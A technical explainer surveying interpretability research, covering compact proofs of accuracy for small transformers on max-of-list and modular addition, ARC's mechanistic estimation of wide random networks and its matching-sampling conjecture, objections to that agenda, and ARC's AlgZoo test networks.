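The attention table A determines how much attention goes from the last number to each number in the list. The copying table C shows how much attending to a number adds to each answer's score, and the direct table D shows how much the last number adds without attention. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

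### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, applied to any weights at all, never returns a figure above the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge accounts of neural networks, describes the calculation as a verifier V that takes the weights θ and an explanation E. For this task, the guarantee is

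$$V(\theta, E) \;\le\; \Pr_t\big[M_\theta(t) = \max(t)\big]$$

where t is a random list and M_θ(t) is the network's answer.

The explanation determines which shortcuts the verifier can take. A wrong explanation can lead to a low accuracy guarantee but not a false one, because the proof has to hold in the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Tests of circuits usually set the rest of the network to zero or average values, but a proof in effect uses whatever values would reduce accuracy the most.

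Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length and its tightness. They measure length by the number of operations in the calculation, since the general argument is short by comparison. Tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. Guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0 per cent requires no computation, so a short proof is only interesting if its bound is reasonably tight.

The guarantees apply only to a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round their results, and Gross and colleagues leave accounting for that rounding to future work.

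### Running every list

The obvious proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million lists and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. If each use of a weight counts as two operations, one run takes about 25,000 operations, and running all the lists takes about 410 billion. Gross and colleagues obtained a much higher estimate from their own code, about 140 trillion operations (2⁴⁷).

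Either figure is manageable, but each additional number in the list multiplies the number of possible lists by 64. For lists of 20 numbers, the same proof would take an estimated 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Attending to large numbers and copying them

Gross and colleagues examined one of the networks closely and then confirmed their findings on all 151.

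The rows of the attention table are nearly identical, so attention hardly depends on which number comes last in the list. Within each row, the entries rise steadily from left to right, and each step up, such as from 49 to 50, multiplies the attention by about 3.4. In the list 12, 30, 50, 47, the number 50 therefore gets about 40 times as much attention as 47, and about 98 per cent of the total.

A table whose rows are all multiples of one another has rank one, so it can be reconstructed from one column and one row of numbers. Singular value decomposition splits any table into rank-one parts, ordered by size. For the attention table, the first part is about 620 times larger than the second.

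In the copying table, the largest entry in nearly every row is on the diagonal, so attending to 50 mainly raises the score of 50. This fails for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists contain only such numbers. The direct table and the terms that depend on position have little effect. When Gross and colleagues set the positional part of the attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

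The network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Because it also attends to the smaller numbers, the verifier has to prove that what the network takes from them never outweighs what it copies from the largest. If the verifier can't prove this for a list, it must count that list as an error.

### Checking three numbers at a time

The first short proof relies on the division into attention, copying and direct contributions, but uses very little information about what the tables contain.

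Suppose a list's largest number is 50, its last is 47, and its other positions hold one 50 and two smaller numbers, such as 12 and 30. For any given wrong answer, one of the two smaller numbers pushes the network towards it at least as strongly as the other does. Replacing the other with a second copy of that number therefore gives a case that is at least as bad. So if the network is right with two 12s and also with two 30s, it must be right with one of each. The proof accounts for order by assuming the worst arrangement.

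There are 50 numbers below 50, so 50 checks can settle 7,500 lists of this kind (the 50 can go in three places, and each of the other two positions has 50 options). The whole proof needs 178,816 checks. Each check involves a largest number, a last number and at most one other, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power or higher.

The verifier calculates tables once and looks up most of what it needs in them, so it uses only about 34 million operations in total, roughly as many as 1,300 runs of the network. The average guaranteed accuracy is 95.3 per cent. The network gets most of the remaining lists right, but the argument cannot certify them.

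The method also works for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on these and applied the same proofs. The accuracy guaranteed by this proof averaged 94.1 per cent for lists of five numbers, 91.4 per cent for ten and 88.4 per cent for 20. Each proof took less than two minutes.

Sampling would give a higher accuracy figure for similar work. If the model made one or two errors on 1,300 random lists, a researcher could be 95 per cent confident that its accuracy is above 99 per cent. But the proof's bound doesn't depend on the luck of a sample. The proof also certifies lists in groups, so someone who expects a different mix of lists can get a bound for that mix by reweighting the groups.

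### Removing another factor of 64

To reduce the computation below the cube of the vocabulary size, the verifier has to stop checking the third number individually, and the content of the tables then starts to matter.

Attending to a smaller number can add about 43 points to a wrong answer's lead over the right one, but the attention a number receives falls by a factor of 3.4 with each step below the largest number. The effect is about 1 point three steps down and about 0.3 four steps down, while the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. The verifier can therefore treat all numbers that are at least some gap below the largest as one group. It assumes that the group receives as much attention as any member could, and adds as much to a wrong answer's lead as any member could, even if these worst cases come from different numbers. It counts a list as an error if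 another number falls inside the gap. For the network Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the gaps are mostly between 1 and 5, and this rule alone counts about 6.9 per cent of lists as errors.

The length of the proof includes the work of checking the gaps but not of finding them, so these figures measure only the computation needed to verify an explanation. A naive search for suitable gaps takes longer than running the network on every list, though Gross and colleagues expect that the search would be easy to speed up.

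Minimizing the parts of a score separately can also underestimate the minimum of the whole score. Suppose one part equals y and another equals −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the two minimums gives −10, because the first minimum uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums, which raises the average guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

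The remaining proofs avoid multiplying out some of the tables. Since the attention table is nearly rank one, the verifier can calculate its main part from the separate weight matrices with few operations and bound the rest. It can do something similar with the direct table. In the formulas below, v is the vocabulary size (64), k is the length of the list (4) and d is the width of the network (32).

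| Proof | How the work grows | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check three numbers at a time | v³k² | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | v²k² + v²d | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention table | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Simplify the direct table instead | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 63.3% |
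| Simplify both | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Simplify the attention table further | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 31.6% |
| Simplify both further | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 28.3% |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks, and Gross and colleagues round the operations to the nearest power of two. The first two steps down the table save a lot of computation. Further steps lower the guarantee without reducing the number of operations. One reason is that every proof still multiplies out the copying table, which takes v²d operations. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound that table with fewer operations, so simplifying the other tables can't reduce the overall growth.

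### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies in total and ran each on all 151 networks. To measure how much understanding a proof uses, they count its unexplained dimensions, which are the values the explanation leaves for the verifier to calculate directly. Running the network on every list leaves about a billion unexplained dimensions, one for each possible answer to each list. Checking three numbers at a time leaves about 16,000, and the proofs below it in the table leave about 4,000 or 8,000.

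Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that understanding makes short proofs possible. But the measure partly guarantees this result, since each unexplained dimension is a value that takes computation to fill in. The pattern does not hold among the shortest proofs, where simplifying the attention table roughly halves the number of unexplained dimensions but doubles the number of operations.

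The other main finding is that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Some networks have attention tables that are closer to rank one, so a rank-one explanation describes them more accurately, and proofs that use this explanation tended to give higher guarantees for those networks. With the proof strategy that showed the clearest trend, the ratio between the first and second parts of the table accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness. However, a typical difference in this ratio between networks went with a difference of only about 2.6 percentage points in the bound.

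Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding of the network give looser bounds on its accuracy. Gross and colleagues explain that a shorter account usually leaves something out, and the verifier has to assume the worst about whatever is missing. They regard a loose bound as a sign of gaps in the explanation. By that standard, "attend to the largest number and copy it" is less complete than it seems, because the shortest proofs based on it can't rule out that the network is wrong most of the time.

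### Small errors that add up

Much of the lost accuracy comes from the small part of the attention table that the rank-one explanation leaves out. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, two entries in the same row of this leftover part differ by at most 1.85. On the same scale, the attention scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 7, so the leftover part hardly affects which number gets the most attention.

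But the verifier can find the figure of 1.85 only by multiplying out the four matrices that make up the leftover part, which is the work it is supposed to avoid. The methods that need less computation bound some or all of the matrices separately and then combine the bounds.

| Method | Limit on the difference | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
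| Multiply them into two, then combine limits | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Combine the largest singular value of each | 43 | 6 |
| Combine limits on the rows of each | 97 | 14 |
| Combine the overall size of each (Frobenius norm) | 2,732 | 390 |

With a limit of 97, the verifier can't rule out that the network attends more to 37 than to 50. The average guarantee in the earlier table falls from 67.5 to 31.6 per cent because the verifier bounds the four matrices separately.

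The limits are so loose because they allow for every error to point in the same direction. Suppose we multiply four 32-by-32 matrices with entries chosen at random from 1 and −1. Each entry of the product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If all the terms had the same sign, the entry would have a magnitude of 32,768, but positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so a typical entry has a magnitude of around 181. A proof that uses this cancellation must show that it happens for these particular matrices, and the only way Gross and colleagues know to show this is to multiply them out.

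They call this problem compounding structureless noise, though the leftovers in their network may have some structure. When they replaced the four matrices with random values of similar sizes, the largest difference averaged 1.31, compared with 1.85 for the actual matrices. They suspect that training allows larger errors for larger numbers, because the largest number in a list is then more likely to be much larger than the next. They found no way to use this to tighten the bound.

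Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, worst-case proofs will become less useful as networks get deeper, even when the explanation is essentially right. They suggest researchers might have to replace guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

The researchers acknowledge that the task is a toy problem, the network has no feedforward layers, and the proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight into how the network works. They don't know whether the approach can scale to larger models, and think this depends mainly on whether anyone can explain those models faithfully.

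The proofs are consistent with the hardness results for networks that encode logic puzzles. The verifier takes about the same time on any weights of this shape, so it would also finish quickly on weights chosen to make analysis difficult, but it would guarantee very little about them.

### Modular addition

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the approach to a transformer with a feedforward layer of 512 ReLU units. The network adds two numbers modulo 59, which means it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent each number a by the waves cos(ka) and sin(ka), for a few frequencies k, and that the feedforward layer doubles the frequency of the combined waves. They established the doubling by running the layer on every input, without explaining how the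 layer does it.

Yip and colleagues discovered that the units together approximate an integral. Each unit has its own phase φ, which shifts its wave to the left or right, and contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. For a frequency k and a possible answer c, the total area is close to

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

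The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The formula works only if a unit's output wave has twice the phase of its input wave, which is almost exactly true in the paper's main network.

The curve's slope is never more than 2, so a program can bound the error of the approximation from the positions and widths of the rectangles alone, without running the layer on any of the 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. Ignoring constant factors, running the layer on every pair takes about 228 million steps. Yip and colleagues aimed for a method that reads through the weights once and does a little work per input, which would take about 69,000 steps.

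For the four frequencies in the main network, the resulting limits on the error were between 48 and 70 per cent of the average size of the integral. The actual errors were between 3 and 5 per cent, so the limits are more than ten times too high. Yip and colleagues count any limit below 100 per cent as informative, but this standard is easy to meet, since a naive calculation already gives 85 per cent. They attribute the gap to effects they don't know how to calculate efficiently, such as regions with too many rectangles partly offsetting neighbouring regions with too few. The limits also apply only to the output of one layer, so they don't guarantee that the network gets any particular share of sums right.

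The explanation fits many other networks, though not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 in total, and in 100 of them every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output. The actual errors were all below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the 358 frequencies in those 100 networks. The median limit for that group was 40 per cent.

Unlike the proofs for the largest number, this analysis revealed something new about the network. The network's scores for each answer fit a formula better without the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, which the earlier account included. That factor is close to zero for some pairs of numbers, so under the earlier account the network would struggle to distinguish the right answer for those pairs. Yip and colleagues found that most units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which supports the correct answer when the main contribution nearly vanishes.

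### Group operations and idealised networks

Addition modulo 59 is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set in which every combination can be undone. So is following one shuffle of a deck of cards with another. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses compact proofs to test an explanation of networks trained on such operations. Two earlier papers had proposed explanations of these networks, but the new one covers internal structure that they missed.

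The proofs supported the explanation for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed to give a useful bound turned out not to work the way the explanation describes. Testing only the networks' answers wouldn't have revealed this.

Other proofs are about idealised networks instead of particular trained ones. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) builds networks for modular addition out of exact cosine and square waves with random phases, modelled on the patterns in trained networks. It proves that their accuracy becomes perfect as the number of hidden units approaches infinity.

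*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that training from random weights leads, in the limit of infinite width, to a network that is always right. The theorem covers a class of groups in which the order of the two elements doesn't matter, including addition modulo 59. The units in this limit work by a kind of majority vote. Each frequency supports the correct answer and some wrong ones, but only the correct answer gets support from every frequency.

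These theorems cover a whole family of networks with one calculation, rather than a separate one for each set of weights. But a real network has a finite number of units, and its waves and phases are only approximately right. Guaranteeing a particular network's accuracy still requires bounding the effect of these deviations, and proofs for trained networks lose most of their tightness at that step.

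## Estimating a random network's average output without running it

Worst-case proofs have to allow for small errors adding up, but an estimate can assume that they mostly cancel, which makes it much more precise but sometimes wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, studies estimates of this kind for a network's average output over random inputs, and aims to do better than sampling. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's weights and structure rather than inferred from sample runs.

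### One neuron

A single ReLU neuron shows how much computation a formula can save. Suppose it outputs ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), and that x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussian inputs, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum is then Gaussian too, with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. ReLU turns the negative half into zeros, so the average output is

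$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/50}}{5\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.995$$

Someone who didn't know the formula could estimate the average by sampling. The output has a variance of about 8.52, so the average of N runs has a standard error of √(8.52/N). Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 85,000 runs, and each further decimal place takes 100 times as many.

The formula is exact because the weighted sum is exactly Gaussian. In the next layer, each neuron adds up ReLU outputs, which are never negative and so can't be Gaussian. For networks with several hidden layers, computing the average exactly is usually intractable, so a mechanistic estimate has to approximate it.

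### Passing a distribution through the layers

Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, a method ARC first described in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants of a layer's activations are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of activations vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution is from one.

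The method starts with the cumulants of the input and computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, without choosing a particular input. Multiplying by a weight matrix W is the easy step. If the activations have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the weighted sums have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. Cumulants of order k transform the same way, with k copies of W.

The activation function φ is harder. To find the mean and variance of one neuron's output, the simplest versions treat its weighted sum as Gaussian and evaluate an integral like the one above. For the covariance of two neurons with Gaussian sums Z₁ and Z₂, there is an infinite series

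$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_1),\phi(Z_2)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,a_k\,b_k\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_1,Z_2]^k$$

Here aₖ and bₖ are numbers that depend on φ and on the mean and variance of each sum. They come from the Hermite expansion of φ, a sum of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs.

Cutting this series short works well when the two sums are only weakly correlated. In a random network of large width n, the correlation between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, which is 1/16 at width 256. For ReLU neurons whose sums have mean zero and that correlation, the first term alone is about 2 per cent too low. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the first term is 27 per cent too low for its variance. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately, and make a similar correction wherever the same neuron appears more than once in a higher-order cumulant. When they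 left out this correction and a smaller one, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

The method also has to stop at some highest order K, because the number of cumulants grows so quickly.

| Highest order K | Largest set of cumulants | Entries at width 256 | Mean squared error falls as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means | 256 | 1/n |
| 2 | Covariances | 65,536 | 1/n² |
| 3 | Third-order cumulants | 16.8 million | 1/n³ |
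| 4 | Fourth-order cumulants | 4.3 billion | 1/n⁴ |

The estimate gets more accurate as the network gets wider because each neuron adds up n small, nearly independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, this sum gets closer to a Gaussian as n grows, so the neglected cumulants matter less. Doubling the width cuts the mean squared error to about a quarter for K = 2 and a sixteenth for K = 4.

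### The theorem and the experiments

For K = 2, updating the covariances takes two matrix multiplications per layer, or about 4n³ operations. A forward pass takes 2n² operations per layer, so the whole estimate takes roughly as much computation as 2n runs of the network, which is 512 runs at width 256. Sampling needs far more runs at that width, on the order of n², or about 65,000, to reduce its mean squared error to the order of 1/n².

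For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues found a way to store the largest set of cumulants in factored form, which saves a further factor of n. They prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and independent Gaussian weights, this version has a mean squared error of O(ε²) and takes time

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \quad\text{compared with}\quad O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{for sampling}$$

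The theorem requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as the width grows, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For less accurate estimates, Wu and colleagues prove only that their method matches sampling. They also assume φ is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, but they expect the proof can be extended. The error is an average over random draws of the weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network.

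The experiments used ReLU networks, each run on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. For networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the method were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling, and in some cases matched its error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, they were around 1,000 times as efficient. Spreading the sample inputs more evenly, a standard technique, improved sampling by a factor of 10 at most.

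These figures are operation counts, not running times. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, ARC acknowledges that its programs often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

The advantage also shrinks with depth. With eight hidden layers, the method does worse than sampling once K reaches 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, so doubling the depth with K = 4 would multiply the error by 16. Sampling error does not grow this way with depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on networks of fixed width as the required error approaches zero.

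The most promising results concern rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their networks with a threshold that outputs 1 if the weighted sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of getting a 1. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. At that probability, 5,695 random runs would almost certainly all give 0. The method also beat the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 100 times smaller.

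Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising an estimate of the difference between them, without running either. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as training makes the smaller network less random.

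The main limitation for explaining trained networks is that training can make a few high-order cumulants very important, and a method that ignores everything above order K will miss them. ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step, which is still missing, is a way to update the estimate after each step of training.

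### Matching sampling on any network

ARC expects an estimator for trained networks to need advice, a string π that describes the particular network's structure, for example by listing which high-order cumulants to track. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that suitable advice always exists.

According to the first version of this conjecture, the matching sampling principle, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that takes the weights θ, advice π and a tolerance ε as input. For every θ, there is some π, at most a fixed multiple of θ in length, that lets the estimator do at least as well as an average of 1/ε² random runs, in at most a fixed multiple of the time those runs take.

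The advice can be as long and unreadable as the network, since only the estimator has to use it. ARC doesn't expect that people can fully understand neural networks, so it judges an explanation by the accuracy of the estimates it makes possible.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a simple argument from its structure puts its average output at 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no argument connecting those 100 inputs to the rest. Even if the network outputs 1 on every input, the estimator can use that fact only if the advice contains the reason.

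It may seem that an estimator with this restriction could never keep up with sampling. ARC argues that it can, because any large gap between a simple estimate and the truth has a cause that the advice could identify. Take the formula

$$(x_1 \text{ and } x_2)\ \text{ and }\ (x_2 \text{ and } x_3)$$

with each variable true half the time. Treating the two brackets as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that the formula is true. The correct figure is 1/8, because both brackets contain x₂, and an estimator that knows about the shared variable can correct for it.

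Part of a circuit's average output may also be accidental. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs but depends only on the first ten, and happens to output 1 on about 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. If the advice identifies the ten inputs that matter, the estimator can try every combination. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that the rest average one half. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that from 512 random runs. Because the gain is sometimes this modest, ARC's principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

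### Keeping the answer out of the advice

As stated so far, the principle is trivially true, because the advice could be the network's average output and the estimator could copy it.

ARC prevents this by using the same advice for many questions. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and the estimator has to find the average over x for a randomly chosen c. Writing G for the estimator and M_θ for the network, the requirement becomes

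$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of estimating from 1/ε² random runs. If the context has 60 bits, there are 2⁶⁰ different averages, far too many to list in advice that is about as long as the weights. The context must be long to rule out such a list, since the 1,024 averages for a ten-bit context would fit easily.

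The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because a particular context c might encode a program designed to be hard to analyse. The advice doesn't depend on c, so it might contain nothing useful about that program.

Wu and colleagues' random networks are a special case of this principle in which the weights are the context, θ is empty, and the estimator needs no advice. ARC reports similar progress on other random problems, including estimating the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. Counting a formula's satisfying assignments exactly is #P-complete in the worst case, but here the estimate only has to be good on average over random formulas.

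### Finding the advice during training

Useful advice might exist but be impossible to find, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into advice, in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. The estimates must be accurate on average over both seeds and contexts. Since E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and update the advice along the way. If E takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small increase.

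Access to the training process could make a network much easier to explain. The structure of a finished network might be as hard to find as the two primes in Rivest's time-lock puzzle, which only the person who chose them knows. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's overview, notes that most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble any program so that reading the code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If they are right, nobody could explain a scrambled network from its weights alone, but someone who had watched its structure develop during training might be able to.

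The estimator doesn't check the advice, because some true advice has no short proof. Suppose training tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can observe and record this, but the estimator has to use the record without verifying it. ARC thinks a version with checkable advice would have to multiply the estimator's time limit by the length of θ. The proofs about small transformers, by contrast, didn't depend on trusting the explanation.

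The form the advice should take is also unclear. One idea is to describe a trained network's weights as a typical random draw from some more structured distribution. The estimator could then use a method designed for random networks, with that distribution in place of independent Gaussian weights. ARC says this doesn't quite work as stated. For example, a model might begin by running its weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The structure that matters might then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights wouldn't reveal it.

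ARC has made only partial progress on training. In 2025, it studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights after that layer. Low-order cumulants may not be enough even for these networks, so ARC's approach uses advice to supply other information about the function. ARC still needed an efficient way to sum the resulting series.

### One estimator for every program

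ARC's principle also covers universal Turing machines, where θ is a program. The machine runs θ on c and x and stops it after a million steps. A single estimator would have to match sampling on every such program, given advice about the program's structure.

A solution to this case would give one for every other architecture. Anyone could rewrite a network as a program that contains its weights and a fixed amount of code for running them, then give that program to the universal estimator. (The limit on steps would have to be high enough for the network to finish.)

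Such an estimator would be consistent with Lloyd's theorem, which rules out large shortcuts for a method that must predict every program. The estimator is always allowed enough time for at least one run, and more as the required accuracy increases. It can therefore be universal without predicting any single output with less computation than running the network takes.

In another version, which ARC calls "arguably bold", the estimator gets no advice and the context c is a random program. As ε shrinks, the estimator would have to approach the right answer for every program, including those with elaborate structure. ARC thinks the estimator would probably have to search for that structure itself.

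### Objections and replies

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) explains why he left ARC, where he worked from October 2023 to January 2025. He gives the full programme roughly no chance of success, while his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent.

One of his doubts is about ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than its statement. A possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but the ARC team could find no simple argument for it. If ARC's belief is right, either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

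Matolcsi is most concerned about facts that a model has picked up from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American history, and its weights don't contain the causes of those events. An explanation of the model therefore has to include that pairing as a brute fact. But if explanations can include brute facts, one of those facts could be that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, which is the kind of claim that needs explaining.

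He also worries that a search rewarding deeper explanations might waste effort. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity connects the two. The search might then use all its compute deriving Newton's laws, which the model doesn't use, before it finds anything relevant to safety.

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that its position had changed. When Matolcsi was there, ARC had been willing to accept that even some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, had no explanation. It now thinks that everything in a purely computational system has one, so an estimator should be able to work out how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out games. The advice also no longer has to be divided among competing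 questions. It describes the structure the network has learned, and the estimator handles unstructured details by spending more time on them.

Brute facts then remain only in data from the outside world, and ARC would look for the simplest ones that account for the model's performance, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". ARC wouldn't start from the assumption that a particular model always behaves well, because that assumption is about as complicated as the model itself.

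This answers part of Matolcsi's objection, but the reply acknowledges that it relies on a stronger conjecture than before. The part about outside data is also untested, and the overview of ARC's programme reports that the group has spent very little time on such data. The overview's simplest example is a network whose inputs come from a Gaussian with an unknown mean. ARC would use samples to estimate the mean and deduce everything else from the weights. The distribution of text that people send to a chatbot is far harder to describe than a Gaussian.

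In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation takes little more work than finding the phenomenon. An earlier ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, identified the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple argument that it would be tractable.

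One reader of Christiano's post said the programme sounded like a bet on P = NP. A reply denied any real connection, and a network that encodes a logic puzzle helps to show why. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, and the puzzle has 60 variables and a single solution, so the average output is 2⁻⁶⁰. Always answering 0 is at least as accurate as sampling until there is time for about 2⁶⁰ runs, which is enough to try every input. Matching sampling on this network therefore doesn't require a fast way to solve the puzzle.

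The lack of worked examples is a more serious problem. The overview says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and turning it into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Christiano says that doing so for the AlgZoo models, a collection of very small networks, would be a huge milestone. He estimates a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

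## Small trained networks that resist full explanation

ARC's best results so far are for random networks, but the networks people want explained are trained. In January 2026, ARC released a collection of very small trained networks as test cases. According to ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), they have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks on short lists. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but has not succeeded.

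ARC thinks interpretability researchers have spent too much time "partially understanding incredibly complex models" and too little fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC considers explaining the AlgZoo networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model.

### Finding the second-largest number

Three of the networks have the same task, which is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a hidden state, a list of d activations that they update after each number. The state h starts at zero. For a list x₀, …, xₙ₋₁, the network computes

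$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\big), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n$$

The matrix Wʰⁱ brings in the new number, Wʰʰ carries over the old state, and Wᵒʰ turns the final state into one score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
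| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

The accuracies are for lists of independent Gaussian numbers. To ARC, explaining one of these networks means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

### Ten weights

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ > x₁ and negative when x₀ < x₁.

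The analysis starts by rescaling the neurons. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive factor and dividing all the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. ARC uses this to make the two input weights +1 and −1. After the first number, x₀, only the first neuron is active if x₀ is positive, and only the second if x₀ is negative. In the rescaled Wʰʰ, each neuron's weight to itself is between −1 and 0, and its weight to the other neuron is at least 1.

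The second number can switch either neuron on or off. If we plot x₀ against x₁, these possibilities divide the plane into six regions, separated by rays from the origin. Within each region,

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$$

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ from region to region. In four of the regions only one neuron is active at the end, and Δ always has the right sign. The other two are wedges around the line x₀ = x₁, one for positive numbers and one for negative. Both neurons are active there, and the network is exactly right only if a₀ = a₁. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

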